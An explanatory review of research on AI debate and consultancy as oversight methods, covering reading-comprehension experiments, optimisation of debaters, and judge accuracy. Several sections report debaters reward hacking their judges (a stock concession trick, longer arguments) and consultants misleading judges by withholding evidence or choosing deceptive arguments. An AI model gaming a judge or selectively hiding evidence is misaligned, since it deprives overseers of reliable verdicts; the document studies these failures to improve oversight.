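# When training AI debaters to persuade makes their judges more accurate

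## What is optimised and what is measured

In AI safety research, debate is a method for getting reliable answers out of a model that knows more than whoever is checking it. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the arguments and picks an answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models this way on tasks too complicated for people to assess directly. The reward is the judge's verdict, so nobody has to know the right answer in advance, but a model that learns to win verdicts might learn to deceive the judge.

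Experiments so far have had mixed results. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that judges of debates about short stories were right more often when the debaters were more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that the methods that made chatbots better at shifting political opinions also made their claims less accurate. Both groups of researchers optimised for the effect on the listener and gave no reward for truth. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), reinforcement learning with a weaker judge has raised accuracy on mathematical reasoning, though the debaters also learned to hack the judge. Much of the difference between these results depends on what each group optimised, what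 it measured, and how the two are connected.

### Debate and consultancy

Here, "debate" always means judge-mediated debate, in which the participants address a judge who decides between them. Some researchers who work on language models use the word for several models that discuss a problem in rounds and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes the two practices.

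To find out what the opponent adds, researchers need a protocol without one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy for this purpose. A single speaker, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge may ask questions. Researchers assign the consultant the right or wrong answer at random, so the judge has no initial reason to believe or disbelieve it. The consultant may write as much in each round as two debaters combined. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, which had three rounds, the limit per round was 150 words for each debater and 300 for a consultant.

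In consultancy, an assistant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. In RLHF, people score or rank a model's replies, a reward model learns to predict those scores, and training then pushes the language model towards replies with high predicted scores. If the people cannot tell true replies from false ones, training rewards whatever sounds true. Consultancy also resembles ordinary use, because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a consultancy judge. But Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a real assistant may be right far more than half the time, so accuracy under consultancy does not estimate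 how often users go wrong in practice.

### The reading test and the hidden text

The reading-comprehension experiments use questions from QuALITY, a dataset by Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021). They hired 22 writers to read whole stories and articles, about 5,000 tokens long on average (a token is a word or part of one), and write questions with four possible answers. Two groups of annotators then tried each question. One group had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to choose an answer, while the other read the whole passage with no time limit. The questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong went into a subset called HARD, which holds 3,360 of the 6,737 questions. Careful readers do well even on these. When new annotators answered a sample, their majority vote matched the official answer on 89.1% of the HARD questions and 93.5% of all questions.

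For debate, experimenters cut the four options to two: the right answer and the "best distractor", the wrong option that untimed annotators most often picked as the strongest. A judge who guesses therefore scores 50%. The story is a hidden text, which the debaters can read but the judge cannot. This gives the debaters an artificial expertise, and the judge can learn about the story only through them. Most of the stories are little-known science fiction, and judges start with almost no idea which answer is right. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's starting probability for either answer was between 45% and 55%.

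Verified quotes are one thing the judge can rely on. In Khan and colleagues' system, software checks whether a debater's quotation exactly matches text in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalisation. The judge sees which quotations matched and is told to trust only those. Michael and colleagues used a similar arrangement with human debaters, whose quotations could reveal up to 1.8% of an average story per round.

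A match proves only that the words are in the story. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a debate about why a family is travelling together. One answer is that they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and the other is that they hope to make money. One debater cites a character's plan to have many children and build up a community. Its opponent cites the grandfather's boast that he made a hundred million dollars. The judge has to decide which of these lines bears on the question without seeing the pages around them.

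### Three ways to optimise a speaker

Best-of-N sampling leaves the model unchanged. The model writes N candidate arguments, a scoring model estimates how likely each is to persuade the judge, and only the top candidate enters the transcript. Khan and colleagues used N up to 32, with a scoring model that, like the judge, had no access to the story. Hackenburg and colleagues applied the same idea to political conversations. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict changes of opinion, and used it at each turn to pick the reply with the highest predicted persuasiveness from 12 or 20 candidates.

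Preference training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It uses pairs of outputs in which one did better than the other. Arnesen and colleagues sampled two speeches for the same side at the same point in a debate, continued the debate from each, and compared the judge's final confidence in that side. Training then made the speech that led to higher confidence more likely relative to the other, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. Both debaters were copies of the model being trained, which is called self-play.

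In reinforcement learning, each output the model produces gets a numerical reward, so pairs are not needed. An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that outputs with high rewards become more frequent. The reward can come directly from a judge or from a reward model that stands in for one.

None of these methods needs an answer key when the score comes from a judge's approval. But any of them can then lead to reward hacking, where the speaker raises its score by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better.

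### Persuasiveness, claim accuracy and judge accuracy

All three methods increase persuasiveness, which is measured in two ways, neither of which depends on who was right. In debate, it is a win rate, the share of questions on which the judge picks the speaker's answer. Khan and colleagues have each pair of debaters swap sides and average the results, because some answers are easier to defend than others. In the political experiments, it is the difference in opinion, in percentage points, between people who talked to a persuading model and a control group who did not.

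Claim accuracy is the share of a speaker's checkable statements that are true. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to rate 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. On a subset of claims, the model's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, which is good agreement, though any single rating could still be wrong.

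Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge ends with the correct answer. It can differ from claim accuracy in either direction. A consultant defending the wrong answer can mislead the judge with only true statements, by quoting real lines and leaving out the one that would refute its case. Michael and colleagues attribute 52% of the errors in their human consultancies to speakers who obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, one of the two debaters always defends a wrong answer, so a transcript may contain many false claims and still lead the judge to the right choice.

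The debate experiments mostly report judge accuracy, while the political ones report claim accuracy. Judge accuracy would be hard to measure in the political experiments because there is no official answer to whether a government should adopt some policy. The two main findings therefore do not strictly contradict each other, since a model's individual claims could in principle become less accurate while its debates became more informative.

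Measurement probably doesn't explain the whole conflict. Khan and colleagues also optimised consultants, using the same kind of question and the same measure, and judge accuracy fell as the consultants became more persuasive.

### How judge accuracy depends on persuasion

A little arithmetic shows how that can happen. Let w_C be the consultant's win rate when it has the correct answer, and w_I its win rate when it has the incorrect one. In the first situation the judge is right whenever the consultant wins. In the other the judge is right whenever the consultant loses, which happens at a rate of 1 − w_I. Each situation makes up half the cases, so

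judge accuracy = ½ (w_C + 1 − w_I).

Suppose optimisation changes an imaginary consultant as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate with the right answer (w_C) | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Win rate with the wrong answer (w_I) | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Average win rate | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Judge accuracy | 60% | 55% |

The consultant has become more persuasive on both sides, but the judge has become less accurate. The consultant's win rate rose by 15 points when it argued for the correct answer and by 25 points when it argued for the incorrect one. The formula for the judge's accuracy can be written as ½ + ½ (w_C − w_I), so accuracy depends only on the gap between the two win rates, which shrank from 0.20 to 0.10.

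Judge accuracy also cannot exceed 1.5 − m when the average win rate, m, is above one half, because w_C cannot exceed 1. The best possible accuracy is 60% at an average win rate of 90%, and 50%, or chance, at 100%. Khan and colleagues add this last point to their data when they fit a trend line for consultancy. Arnesen and colleagues observe that the judge in those experiments agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. Its accuracy therefore had to be below 60%, whatever the consultants said, so part of the decline under consultancy is due to the judge's credulity.

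Debate between two copies of a model has no such ceiling. One side's win is the other's loss, so the average win rate is 50% however skilled the copies become, and judge accuracy is simply the rate at which the right side wins. Khan and colleagues express the advantage of the right side with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. They give each debater one rating for arguing correct answers, E_C, and another for arguing incorrect ones, E_I. For two copies of the same debater the predicted accuracy is

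1 / (1 + 10^((E_I − E_C)/400)).

If the correct and incorrect ratings are equal, the judge's accuracy is 50%. A 100-point advantage for the correct rating raises it to about 64%, and a 200-point advantage to about 76%. If optimisation adds 150 points to both ratings, the debaters become much harder for others to beat, but the judge's accuracy doesn't change. If it adds 150 points to the correct rating and 50 to the incorrect one, a 100-point advantage becomes 200 and accuracy rises from about 64% to about 76%.

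In either protocol, greater persuasiveness improves judge accuracy only if it helps the right side more than the wrong side. Accuracy can also rise because the wrong side stops trying. Khan and colleagues found that models trained with RLHF often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. If debaters always conceded in that position, the judge would get a perfect score, but the protocol would be useless on questions where the debaters themselves did not know the right answer. The researchers therefore tuned their prompts to win more debates, never to raise accuracy directly.

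### Why the right side might gain more

The oldest explanation for the gain in accuracy is that each debater faces an opponent. As Michael and colleagues put it, debate rewards honesty as long as it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A false claim then does its speaker more harm than good. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) offers some support, because it found that models were most persuasive when they defended positions they already held. That evidence is indirect, since a model's belief may be false, in which case the same tendency favours the wrong answer. An opponent might also help without refuting anything, by showing the judge the other side's evidence.

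An opponent may be of little use unless the judge can check some of what the debaters say. Khan and colleagues restrict their conclusions to settings where debaters can present verified evidence. They note that without it, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer is correct. The opponent could call this a fabrication, but the judge would have only the two debaters' claims to go on.

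The questions also had fixed correct answers. Khan and colleagues kept only those that every untimed annotator had answered correctly and found unambiguous. The story behind such a question plausibly contains better evidence for one side, so a debater would gain more from searching harder when it argues for that side. A question about which policy to prefer need not have a similar imbalance.

These are hypotheses, and comparing the two headline experiments cannot decide between them. The debates of Khan and colleagues had an opponent, checkable quotations and a correct answer, while the political conversations had a single speaker, fact-checking only afterwards, and no answer key. Consultancy on QuALITY is better evidence because it removes only the opponent. Accuracy fell there under optimisation, which suggests that checkable quotations and a correct answer are not enough by themselves,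 though the agreeable judge makes this result weaker evidence than it looks. Testing whether an opponent is enough without the other two requires experiments with rival speakers and either no hidden text or no correct answer.

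## Selecting the most persuasive arguments on reading-comprehension questions

### Debates written by people

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports the earliest debate experiments on QuALITY. People who knew a story wrote one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Other people, who had not read the whole story, then saw both arguments and tried to answer the question. The arguments did not make them more accurate, although short extracts that a person had picked from the story did.

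Each side had made only one argument, so the group added replies in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Professional writers attacked the existing arguments and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose the answer they were defending. The 16 judges could look at the story but had only five minutes for each decision. They always saw the extracts, and the researchers varied whether they also saw the arguments.

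With only the extracts, judges answered correctly 74.8% of the time, answered incorrectly 17.5% of the time, and otherwise abstained. When the arguments and replies were added, they were correct 72.2% of the time and incorrect 20.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Poor writing doesn't seem to explain why the arguments didn't help. The researchers graded a sample of them, and the average score was above 7 out of 10, with arguments for right answers scoring higher than those for wrong ones.

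Michael and colleagues then changed several things at once. Earlier judges were shown extracts but could also skim the story, and perhaps learned more from skimming than from the arguments. The new judges could read only the extracts. They could also ask questions between rounds, and each debate continued until the judge chose to stop, so debaters always had to expect another reply.

Twelve of the 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between people and in 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that barely reaches statistical significance (p = 0.04). This doesn't contradict the null results, because Parrish and colleagues compared arguments with no arguments, while Michael and colleagues compared two speakers with one. So much changed between the experiments that nobody can say which change mattered most. The comparison of debate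 with consultancy is also slightly imperfect, since the researchers added consultancy partway through data collection and the participants changed over those months.

With GPT-4 as the debater, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 made poor use of the story, and 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. As a consultant with the wrong answer, it fooled the judge only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants. Judges did better when GPT-4 defended a wrong answer than when it defended a right one, perhaps because its lies were clumsy enough to spot.

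Judges were more accurate in debate with skilled human speakers than with GPT-4 (84% versus 78%), but less accurate in consultancy (74% versus 80%). Michael and colleagues took this as a sign that debate would improve as AI debaters became more skilled. The evidence was weak, because neither difference was statistically significant and GPT-4 differs from a student debater in many ways besides skill. A better test would need debaters whose persuasiveness could be varied in smaller steps.

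### How the stronger debaters were made

Khan and colleagues built such debaters from OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. They ran the experiments between November 2023 and January 2024, so the results come from models that are now several generations old.

The two debaters write simultaneously in each of the three rounds. They are told to present an opening case, then attack the opponent's argument, then defend their own. Before writing, each debater makes private notes listing quotations it might use. The software discards arguments shorter than 70 words or longer than 150.

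To choose an argument by best-of-N, the software first checks the quotations in every candidate. It then estimates how each would fare with the judge. Because the opponent's argument for that round doesn't exist yet, the software puts each candidate into the transcript opposite a stock reply, in which the opponent says only that its own answer is better. GPT-4-Turbo, which has not read the story, reads this transcript and names the winning answer with a single letter. The real debate uses the candidate for which GPT-4-Turbo assigns the highest probability to the debater's letter.

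In one published example, a debater argues that a story's narrator does not consider a man posing as an alien to be a hero. Two candidate arguments support this with different quotations. Khan and colleagues give their scores as logarithms, which convert to about 99.98% and 95.4%. Both arguments would probably have won against the stock reply, so the selection only had to find the more convincing of two good arguments.

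Khan and colleagues also tried critique-and-refinement. A critic model with access to the story writes several criticisms of a draft argument, a scoring model picks the most helpful one, and the debater revises its draft. Debaters were more persuasive with this method than with no optimisation, but less persuasive than with best-of-N. They also conceded more often, because the critic's advice to a debater defending the wrong answer sometimes required it to give up its case.

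Khan and colleagues created 20 debaters by varying the models and settings. To rank them, they held a Swiss tournament, a format common in chess that pairs players with similar records in each round. The four rounds produced 40 pairings. Each pair debated 291 questions twice, swapping sides, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. They calculated the Elo ratings from the debaters' win rates.

They measured judge accuracy by having each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 questions that weren't used for the ratings. If the ratings and accuracies had come from the same questions, a few unusual questions could have raised both. Using separate questions tests whether a debater's rating predicts judge accuracy on new ones.

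### Accuracy in the three conditions

The main comparison used GPT-4-Turbo as debater and consultant, with the best of 16 candidates at every turn.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The model judge was no better than chance on its own, so it probably had not memorized the stories during training. With the full story, its accuracy was 92.5%. Debate closed about three fifths of the gap between these two accuracies, while consultancy closed very little of it.

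Human judges did better than the model in every condition. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges through an annotation company and kept 21, chosen for how well they agreed with one another and how clearly they explained their decisions, so that the answers to the hard questions did not influence the selection. These judges made 953 decisions on 47 questions. Some of them could question the debaters between rounds, but this made no difference to their accuracy in debate. That is surprising, since a judge who can ask about doubts ought to learn more, and Michael and colleagues had expected such questions to be useful.

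Judges in debates also had a better sense of when they were right. Setting aside decisions that judges of non-interactive debates made with less than 75% confidence leaves 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those is 94%. This matters in practical use because the uncertain cases can go to someone else.

Khan and colleagues reviewed all 161 wrong decisions. In 67% of the mistaken debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly, often missing a line that would have settled the question. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. A more skilful debater would choose bad quotations less often, but a more skilful consultant would be even better at withholding evidence. This suggests that persuasiveness should have opposite effects on judges' accuracy in the two protocols, and with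 model judges it did.

### The right side gains more

In the tournament, models were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters. In debates between copies of the same model, judges were also more accurate when the debaters were higher-rated. When Khan and colleagues replaced GPT-4-Turbo with Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, accuracy still rose with debater strength, although the arguments had been chosen to appeal to GPT-4-Turbo.

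A correlation across 20 debaters could easily mislead, because the ratings depended more on the underlying model than on the amount of selection. GPT-4-Turbo presumably understands a story better than GPT-3.5-Turbo, and would find better evidence for the right answer even without optimisation. Changing N while keeping the model the same gives cleaner evidence. Khan and colleagues report that accuracy also rose in this comparison, for both GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1.

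The changes in persuasiveness were modest, however. With GPT-4-Turbo judging, the version of GPT-4-Turbo that chose from 16 candidates beat the version that chose from 4 in about 53% of debates. The versions that chose from 16 and from 32 won about equally often. Khan and colleagues suggest that the higher randomness setting they used to get 32 varied candidates may have produced worse ones. Training the weights could increase persuasiveness much more than selecting among a few dozen candidates did, and this experiment did not test whether the trend would continue at that level.

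Judge accuracy also depended on which model scored the arguments. When Khan and colleagues chose arguments with the base version of GPT-4, which had no training as an assistant, accuracy was lower and rose less clearly with debater strength. Reward hacking should have produced the opposite result, since a scorer identical to the judge should be best at finding arguments that exploit the judge's particular errors. At this level of optimisation, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences seem to have been a fairly good guide to the truth. But the base model also strongly tended to prefer one answer position, so it may simply have been a bad scorer.

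The evidence is thinner for human judges. Before the main study, Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller trials with GPT-4 models, including one with no selection of arguments. Across these trials and the main study, people's accuracy in non-interactive debates ranged only from 86% to 92%. This suggests that selection had at most a small effect, although each trial used different questions. Accuracy did fall in a later trial with weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with 4 candidate arguments and GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16, but these models are weaker readers as well as weaker persuaders. People were also about equally accurate with either debater, even though the two models' Elo ratings from model judges differed by 139 points.

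Khan and colleagues also note that RLHF had inclined their debaters towards honesty, so it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. If the right side wins because its opponent is reluctant to lie, it could lose that advantage against a model that lies willingly. Reluctance probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, though. In consultancy, choosing among candidate arguments helped the wrong side more, as one would expect if the selection removed half-hearted arguments for wrong answers. In debate, the same kind of selection helped the right side more, so having an opponent seems to have outweighed this effect.

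The objection still applies, because best-of-N can only choose among the arguments that an honesty-trained model will write. A course project, *AI debate stability addressing self defeating responses* (2024), aimed to study actively deceptive debaters. It reports a prompting method that avoided most concessions, but cautions that the results could depend on the exact wording of the prompt when GPT-3.5 was the judge.

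### More persuasive consultants, less accurate judges

Khan and colleagues optimised consultants in the same way and found that their judge became less accurate as the consultants' win rate rose. Their explanation is that RLHF had already made the models good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones. Selection could therefore improve the arguments for wrong answers more, including by picking deceptive ones.

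With the best of 16 candidates, the judge's accuracy was 54%. This implies that the judge accepted the consultant's answer only eight percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

Some of the decline may be due to the judge's credulity, and a more sceptical judge's accuracy might have fallen less or not at all. When Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants to persuade in a single turn, judge accuracy tended to rise with the consultant's strength, although the trend was not statistically significant. So the effect of optimising a speaker without an opponent depends on how the judge responds to hearing only one side, and accuracy need not decline.

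Two further results suggest that a general lack of ability doesn't fully explain the judge's difficulty with consultancy. More capable model judges were clearly more accurate in debate, but hardly any better in consultancy. And when Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge each transcript several times and took the majority verdict, accuracy rose by 4 percentage points in debate but fell by up to half a point in consultancy. Voting removes mistakes that vary from one reading to the next, but not those caused by a one-sided selection of evidence, which misleads the judge in the same way each time.

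Human judges were less credulous than the model, scoring 78% in consultancy against its 54%, though they still scored ten points lower than they did in debate. This gap is the strongest evidence that an opponent helps, because it doesn't depend on GPT-4-Turbo's habit of agreeing. But it comes from only one level of persuasiveness, so it doesn't show whether people would also do worse as consultants became more persuasive.

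### Rebuttal and the number of rounds

Khan and colleagues tested debates of up to six rounds and found that model judges did best after only one or two. In longer debates, GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate, while weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse. Arnesen and colleagues, who trained debaters to win, found judges equally accurate after one turn and after two. If an opponent helped mainly by refuting false claims, longer debates should give better results, because debaters can't rebut each other's specific arguments in the first round, before they have seen them.

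For model judges, much of the benefit seems to come from seeing the best evidence for both answers. The correct answer may still be easier to defend than a wrong one, but the advantage appears before anyone has exposed a lie.

The evidence from human judges is less clear. In a quarter of the wrongly judged debates that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. In about a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong in Khan and colleagues' human study, the debater with the right answer had failed to respond properly to its opponent. A rebuttal might have helped those judges, but neither count measures how often it would have changed their minds.

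Consultancy, by contrast, became more accurate with more rounds, because consultants became less persuasive, including those defending wrong answers. Khan and colleagues think that repeated questioning made the judge less inclined to agree with the consultant. A judge who keeps asking questions can therefore do some of what an opponent would do, but without having read the story.

### Quotations and arguments

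Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations mattered by running debates and consultancies in three forms. Speakers could only argue in their own words in one form, could only present quotations in another, and could do both in the usual form. GPT-4-Turbo played every part, and the speakers chose from 16 candidates.

Under both protocols, the judge was least accurate with arguments alone, more accurate with the usual mixture of arguments and quotations, and most accurate with quotations alone. Khan and colleagues explain that a speaker with the wrong answer can lie more easily without quotations, whereas a speaker limited to quotations has to find real lines that support its case. Adding prose to the quotations let the wrong side make weak evidence look better, and accuracy fell.

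This resembles the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, in which extracts from the story helped readers but arguments did not. The judges in the human study also seem to have found the text more useful than the arguments. Of the 16 who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Khan and colleagues still kept the arguments in their main experiments because they wanted a format that read naturally and was closer to how people use language models. Quotations alone would also work poorly for some questions. In 26% of the debates judged wrongly in the human study, the right answer was hard to demonstrate by quoting.

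The quotations also suggest how optimising for approval could have favoured the truth even though it didn't use the right answers. Debaters with best-of-N or critique-and-refinement used more verified quotes on average, whichever model they were built on, and the stronger debaters tended to use longer ones. The scoring model favoured verified quotes, so selection brought more of the story's actual text into the debate. If the story contains better evidence for the right answer, this helps the debater arguing for that answer more than the opponent.

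For that to work, the judge must take into account whether a quotation is real, and at first it did not. When Khan and colleagues relabeled one side's verified quotations as unverified in some transcripts, the judge's accuracy stayed the same. They then rewrote its instructions to explain the labels and stress their importance. After that, accuracy fell when they removed the verified label from the right side's quotations and rose when they removed it from the wrong side's. Checkable evidence therefore helped partly because the judge was carefully prompted, and even the final judge sometimes accepted quotations it had been told not to trust.

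Khan and colleagues expect useful debates in other fields to need evidence comparable to quotations, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics. They also note that a model may know things it cannot cite. The quotation experiment supports this caution, since judges were less accurate without quotations. But it tested only one level of persuasiveness, so it does not show how accuracy without quotations would change as debaters become more persuasive. Accuracy might rise from a lower starting point, stay flat, or fall as it did in consultancy.

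### Winning with longer arguments

Persuasiveness can also rise for reasons unrelated to evidence. In a small tournament, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, and GPT-4-Turbo, as judge, rated the longer ones higher. In the researchers' earlier attempts at critique-and-refinement, debaters won more often, but their revised arguments were also much longer, so the researchers could not tell whether the arguments were any better.

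A debater that wins by writing more is reward hacking, and if length helps both sides equally, its rating rises without any gain in judge accuracy. Khan and colleagues used the strict word limits described above to counter this. They also had the judge read every debate twice, once in each order, to counter any preference for an answer based on its position in the transcript.

These precautions are sensible, and without them the ratings would have meant little. But with them in place, the main result shows only that optimising for approval improved accuracy after the researchers had found the judge's most obvious weaknesses by hand and closed them off. Best-of-N is unlikely to find the remaining weaknesses, because it only picks from what the model happens to write. A training method that rewards whatever wins would be more likely to find them.

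### An overstated title and a small replication

When the paper appeared, some readers objected that the present tense in its title, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, makes the result sound like a general law, and that "led" would have matched the evidence better. They worried that people who saw only the title, especially those working on AI policy, would conclude that more persuasive AI is good for the truth. Others replied that a title has to be short and that the paper discusses its limits. The criticism is fair on the substance. All the positive results come from one dataset with a hidden text, and Khan and colleagues' attempts without one, described in an appendix, mostly failed. The paper also found that more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate.

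*Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, a course project by Fleming posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports the simpler claim that debate helps judges answer correctly. Fleming ran the original researchers' code on 40 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role, for about $60. The judge was right on 40% of questions without help, 82.5% after a debate and 85% when it could read the story. It was right on 75% after interactive debates, in which it could ask questions.

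The judge was credulous, siding with the consultant in 66 of the 80 consultancies. It was right 97.5% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer, but only 32.5% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Its average accuracy was 65% (Fleming's post gives 57.5%, apparently because of an arithmetic error). Since the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, a judge that agreed with it this often could have been right at most 67.5% of the time.

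Because Fleming used the original code, the replication would repeat any error in it. It also set N to 1, so it did not select arguments for persuasiveness and could not test the central finding. Accuracy in these unoptimised debates was higher than the 76% that Khan and colleagues obtained with the best of 16 candidates. But with only 40 questions, the standard error is about six percentage points, so the difference is weak evidence against their trend. A proper replication would need to vary N on a much larger set of questions.

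## Training a model to win debates against itself

### Reinforcement learning at Anthropic

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an early attempt to train debaters on QuALITY instead of selecting among their arguments. The debaters and the judge all started as versions of Anthropic's Claude 2, and the story was hidden from the judge.

Each debater wrote a single speech without seeing the other's and could include as many verified quotes as it liked. Anthropic had tried longer debates, but the models ignored their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds.

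The winning debater's reward was the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers, and the loser received a penalty of the same size. A debater therefore gained more from convincing the judge thoroughly than from winning narrowly.

Initial experiments trained only the debater, which learned a trick for defending wrong answers. It would concede that the other answer might look right at first glance, then claim that a closer look supported its own. The judge favoured this formula regardless of the story's content. Radhakrishnan then trained the judge alongside the debater, using questions with known answers. The trick stopped being a problem, presumably because the judge learned that the formula tended to accompany wrong answers.

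This is reward hacking, and fixing it required questions with known answers. In the longer term, Anthropic planned to train a judge on such questions and then use it, unchanged, on new kinds of questions, but this experiment did not reach that stage.

On 500 questions kept out of training, later versions of the debater beat earlier ones. The judge's accuracy, averaged over all the debaters, also rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. These percentages compare successive versions of the judge, so they show that a judge improves when it learns from correct answers. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, took the rise as a sign that the whole system was getting better at finding the truth even as dishonest debaters became more effective. But when Radhakrishnan compared debaters of different strengths, debater strength did not greatly affect the judge's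 accuracy.

Radhakrishnan suspected that the models were not yet capable enough. The effect may also have been too small to detect. Training raised the debaters' rating by only about 100 Elo points, according to Bowman. With 500 questions, the standard error of each accuracy figure is about two percentage points.

### A judge that is harder to persuade

Arnesen and colleagues tried again with a different model and kept the judge fixed throughout training. They first had to deal with judges' tendency to believe consultants too readily, which had made Khan and colleagues' consultancy results hard to interpret. Without further training, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with their consultants 72% of the time. It was also overconfident, so its confidence would have been a poor reward.

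The researchers therefore trained GPT-4-Turbo further on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from earlier experiments, teaching it to predict each human judge's verdict and confidence. About 10% of those verdicts were wrong, and the researchers left them in, so the model learned from human judgements rather than the correct answers. The retrained judge was more accurate, and its confidence more closely matched how often it was right.

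For consultancy, the judge's instructions added further protection by telling it to trust only verified quotes and to consider whether a consultant arguing for the right answer would have had a stronger case.

The debaters were based on a version of Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, that had been adapted to read long texts. Arnesen and colleagues first trained it to imitate 2,574 debate speeches. Some came from Michael and colleagues' human debaters, but most came from Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo debaters, whose speeches were each the best of 32 candidates. They trained a consultant the same way on consultancy speeches. They then trained these models further against the judge.

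### Turning the judge's confidence into training data

Each debate had two turns, and both debaters wrote simultaneously in each, so only the second speeches could answer the opponent. To find out which speeches worked, Arnesen and colleagues branched the debates. One debater wrote two alternative opening speeches while its opponent wrote one, which gave two versions of the first turn. In each version, the same debater then wrote two second speeches, making four complete debates. At the end of each, the judge gave its confidence in that debater's answer.

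A second speech appears in only one of these debates, so its score is the judge's confidence at the end of that debate. An opening speech appears in two, so its score is the average of the judge's final confidences. If the debates that follow one opening end with confidences of 70% and 60%, and those that follow the other end with 50% and 40%, the openings score 65% and 45%.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method of preference training, would record only that the first opening was better. Arnesen and colleagues changed the method so that the size of the difference also counts. Apart from a small extra term, their loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible, is

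loss = H( σ(γ(C₁ − C₂)), σ(β(r₁ − r₂)) ).

C₁ and C₂ are the scores of the two speeches. The function σ converts any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The first probability in the formula is how strongly the model *should* prefer speech 1. The constant γ controls how much a difference in the judge's confidence matters. For debaters, γ is 7, which gives a target of about 80% for the openings above. If they had scored 0.65 and 0.64, the target would have been only 52%.

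The second probability is how strongly the model currently prefers speech 1. r₁ is the log of the ratio of speech 1's probability under the current model to its probability under the imitation-trained model, and r₂ is the same for speech 2. H is the cross-entropy, which for a given target is smallest when the two probabilities agree. The constant β limits how far the model moves from its starting point. The extra term pushes the model to raise the probability of the better speech, since the comparison alone could also be satisfied by lowering the probability of the worse one.

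In a trial, debaters trained with this loss beat those trained with ordinary DPO. The main training then took two rounds, each adding 7,512 pairs of speeches from 1,252 questions.

### Better debaters and more accurate verdicts

Arnesen and colleagues used 433 HARD questions to compare versions of the debater saved at different stages of training. The imitation-trained debater won 31% of rounds against the other versions, and the fully trained one won 67%. In rounds between these two, the fully trained debater won 82.5%.

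When each version of the debater argued against a copy of itself, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained version than with the imitation-trained one (p < 0.000001). The debaters had not been rewarded for accuracy, and the judge had never trained on their debates. So this gain, unlike the rise in Radhakrishnan's experiment, came from the debaters.

The rise in judges' accuracy is small compared with how much more persuasive the debaters became. Winning 82.5% of the time corresponds to a lead of about 270 Elo points. Near the average accuracy of 77%, a rise of 4 points means the right side's advantage over the wrong side grew by only about 40 Elo points. The comparison is rough, because Arnesen and colleagues decide each win by combining two debates with the sides swapped, but it suggests that training made both sides much more convincing and favoured the right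 side only slightly.

The consultants also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate. The judge sided with the imitation-trained consultant 36% of the time and with the fully trained one about 50% of the time. Average accuracy in consultancy was 68%. If accuracy was 68% both before and after training, the consultant's win rate rose by about 14 percentage points both when it argued for the right answer (from about 54% to 68%) and when it argued for the wrong one (from about 18% to 32%).

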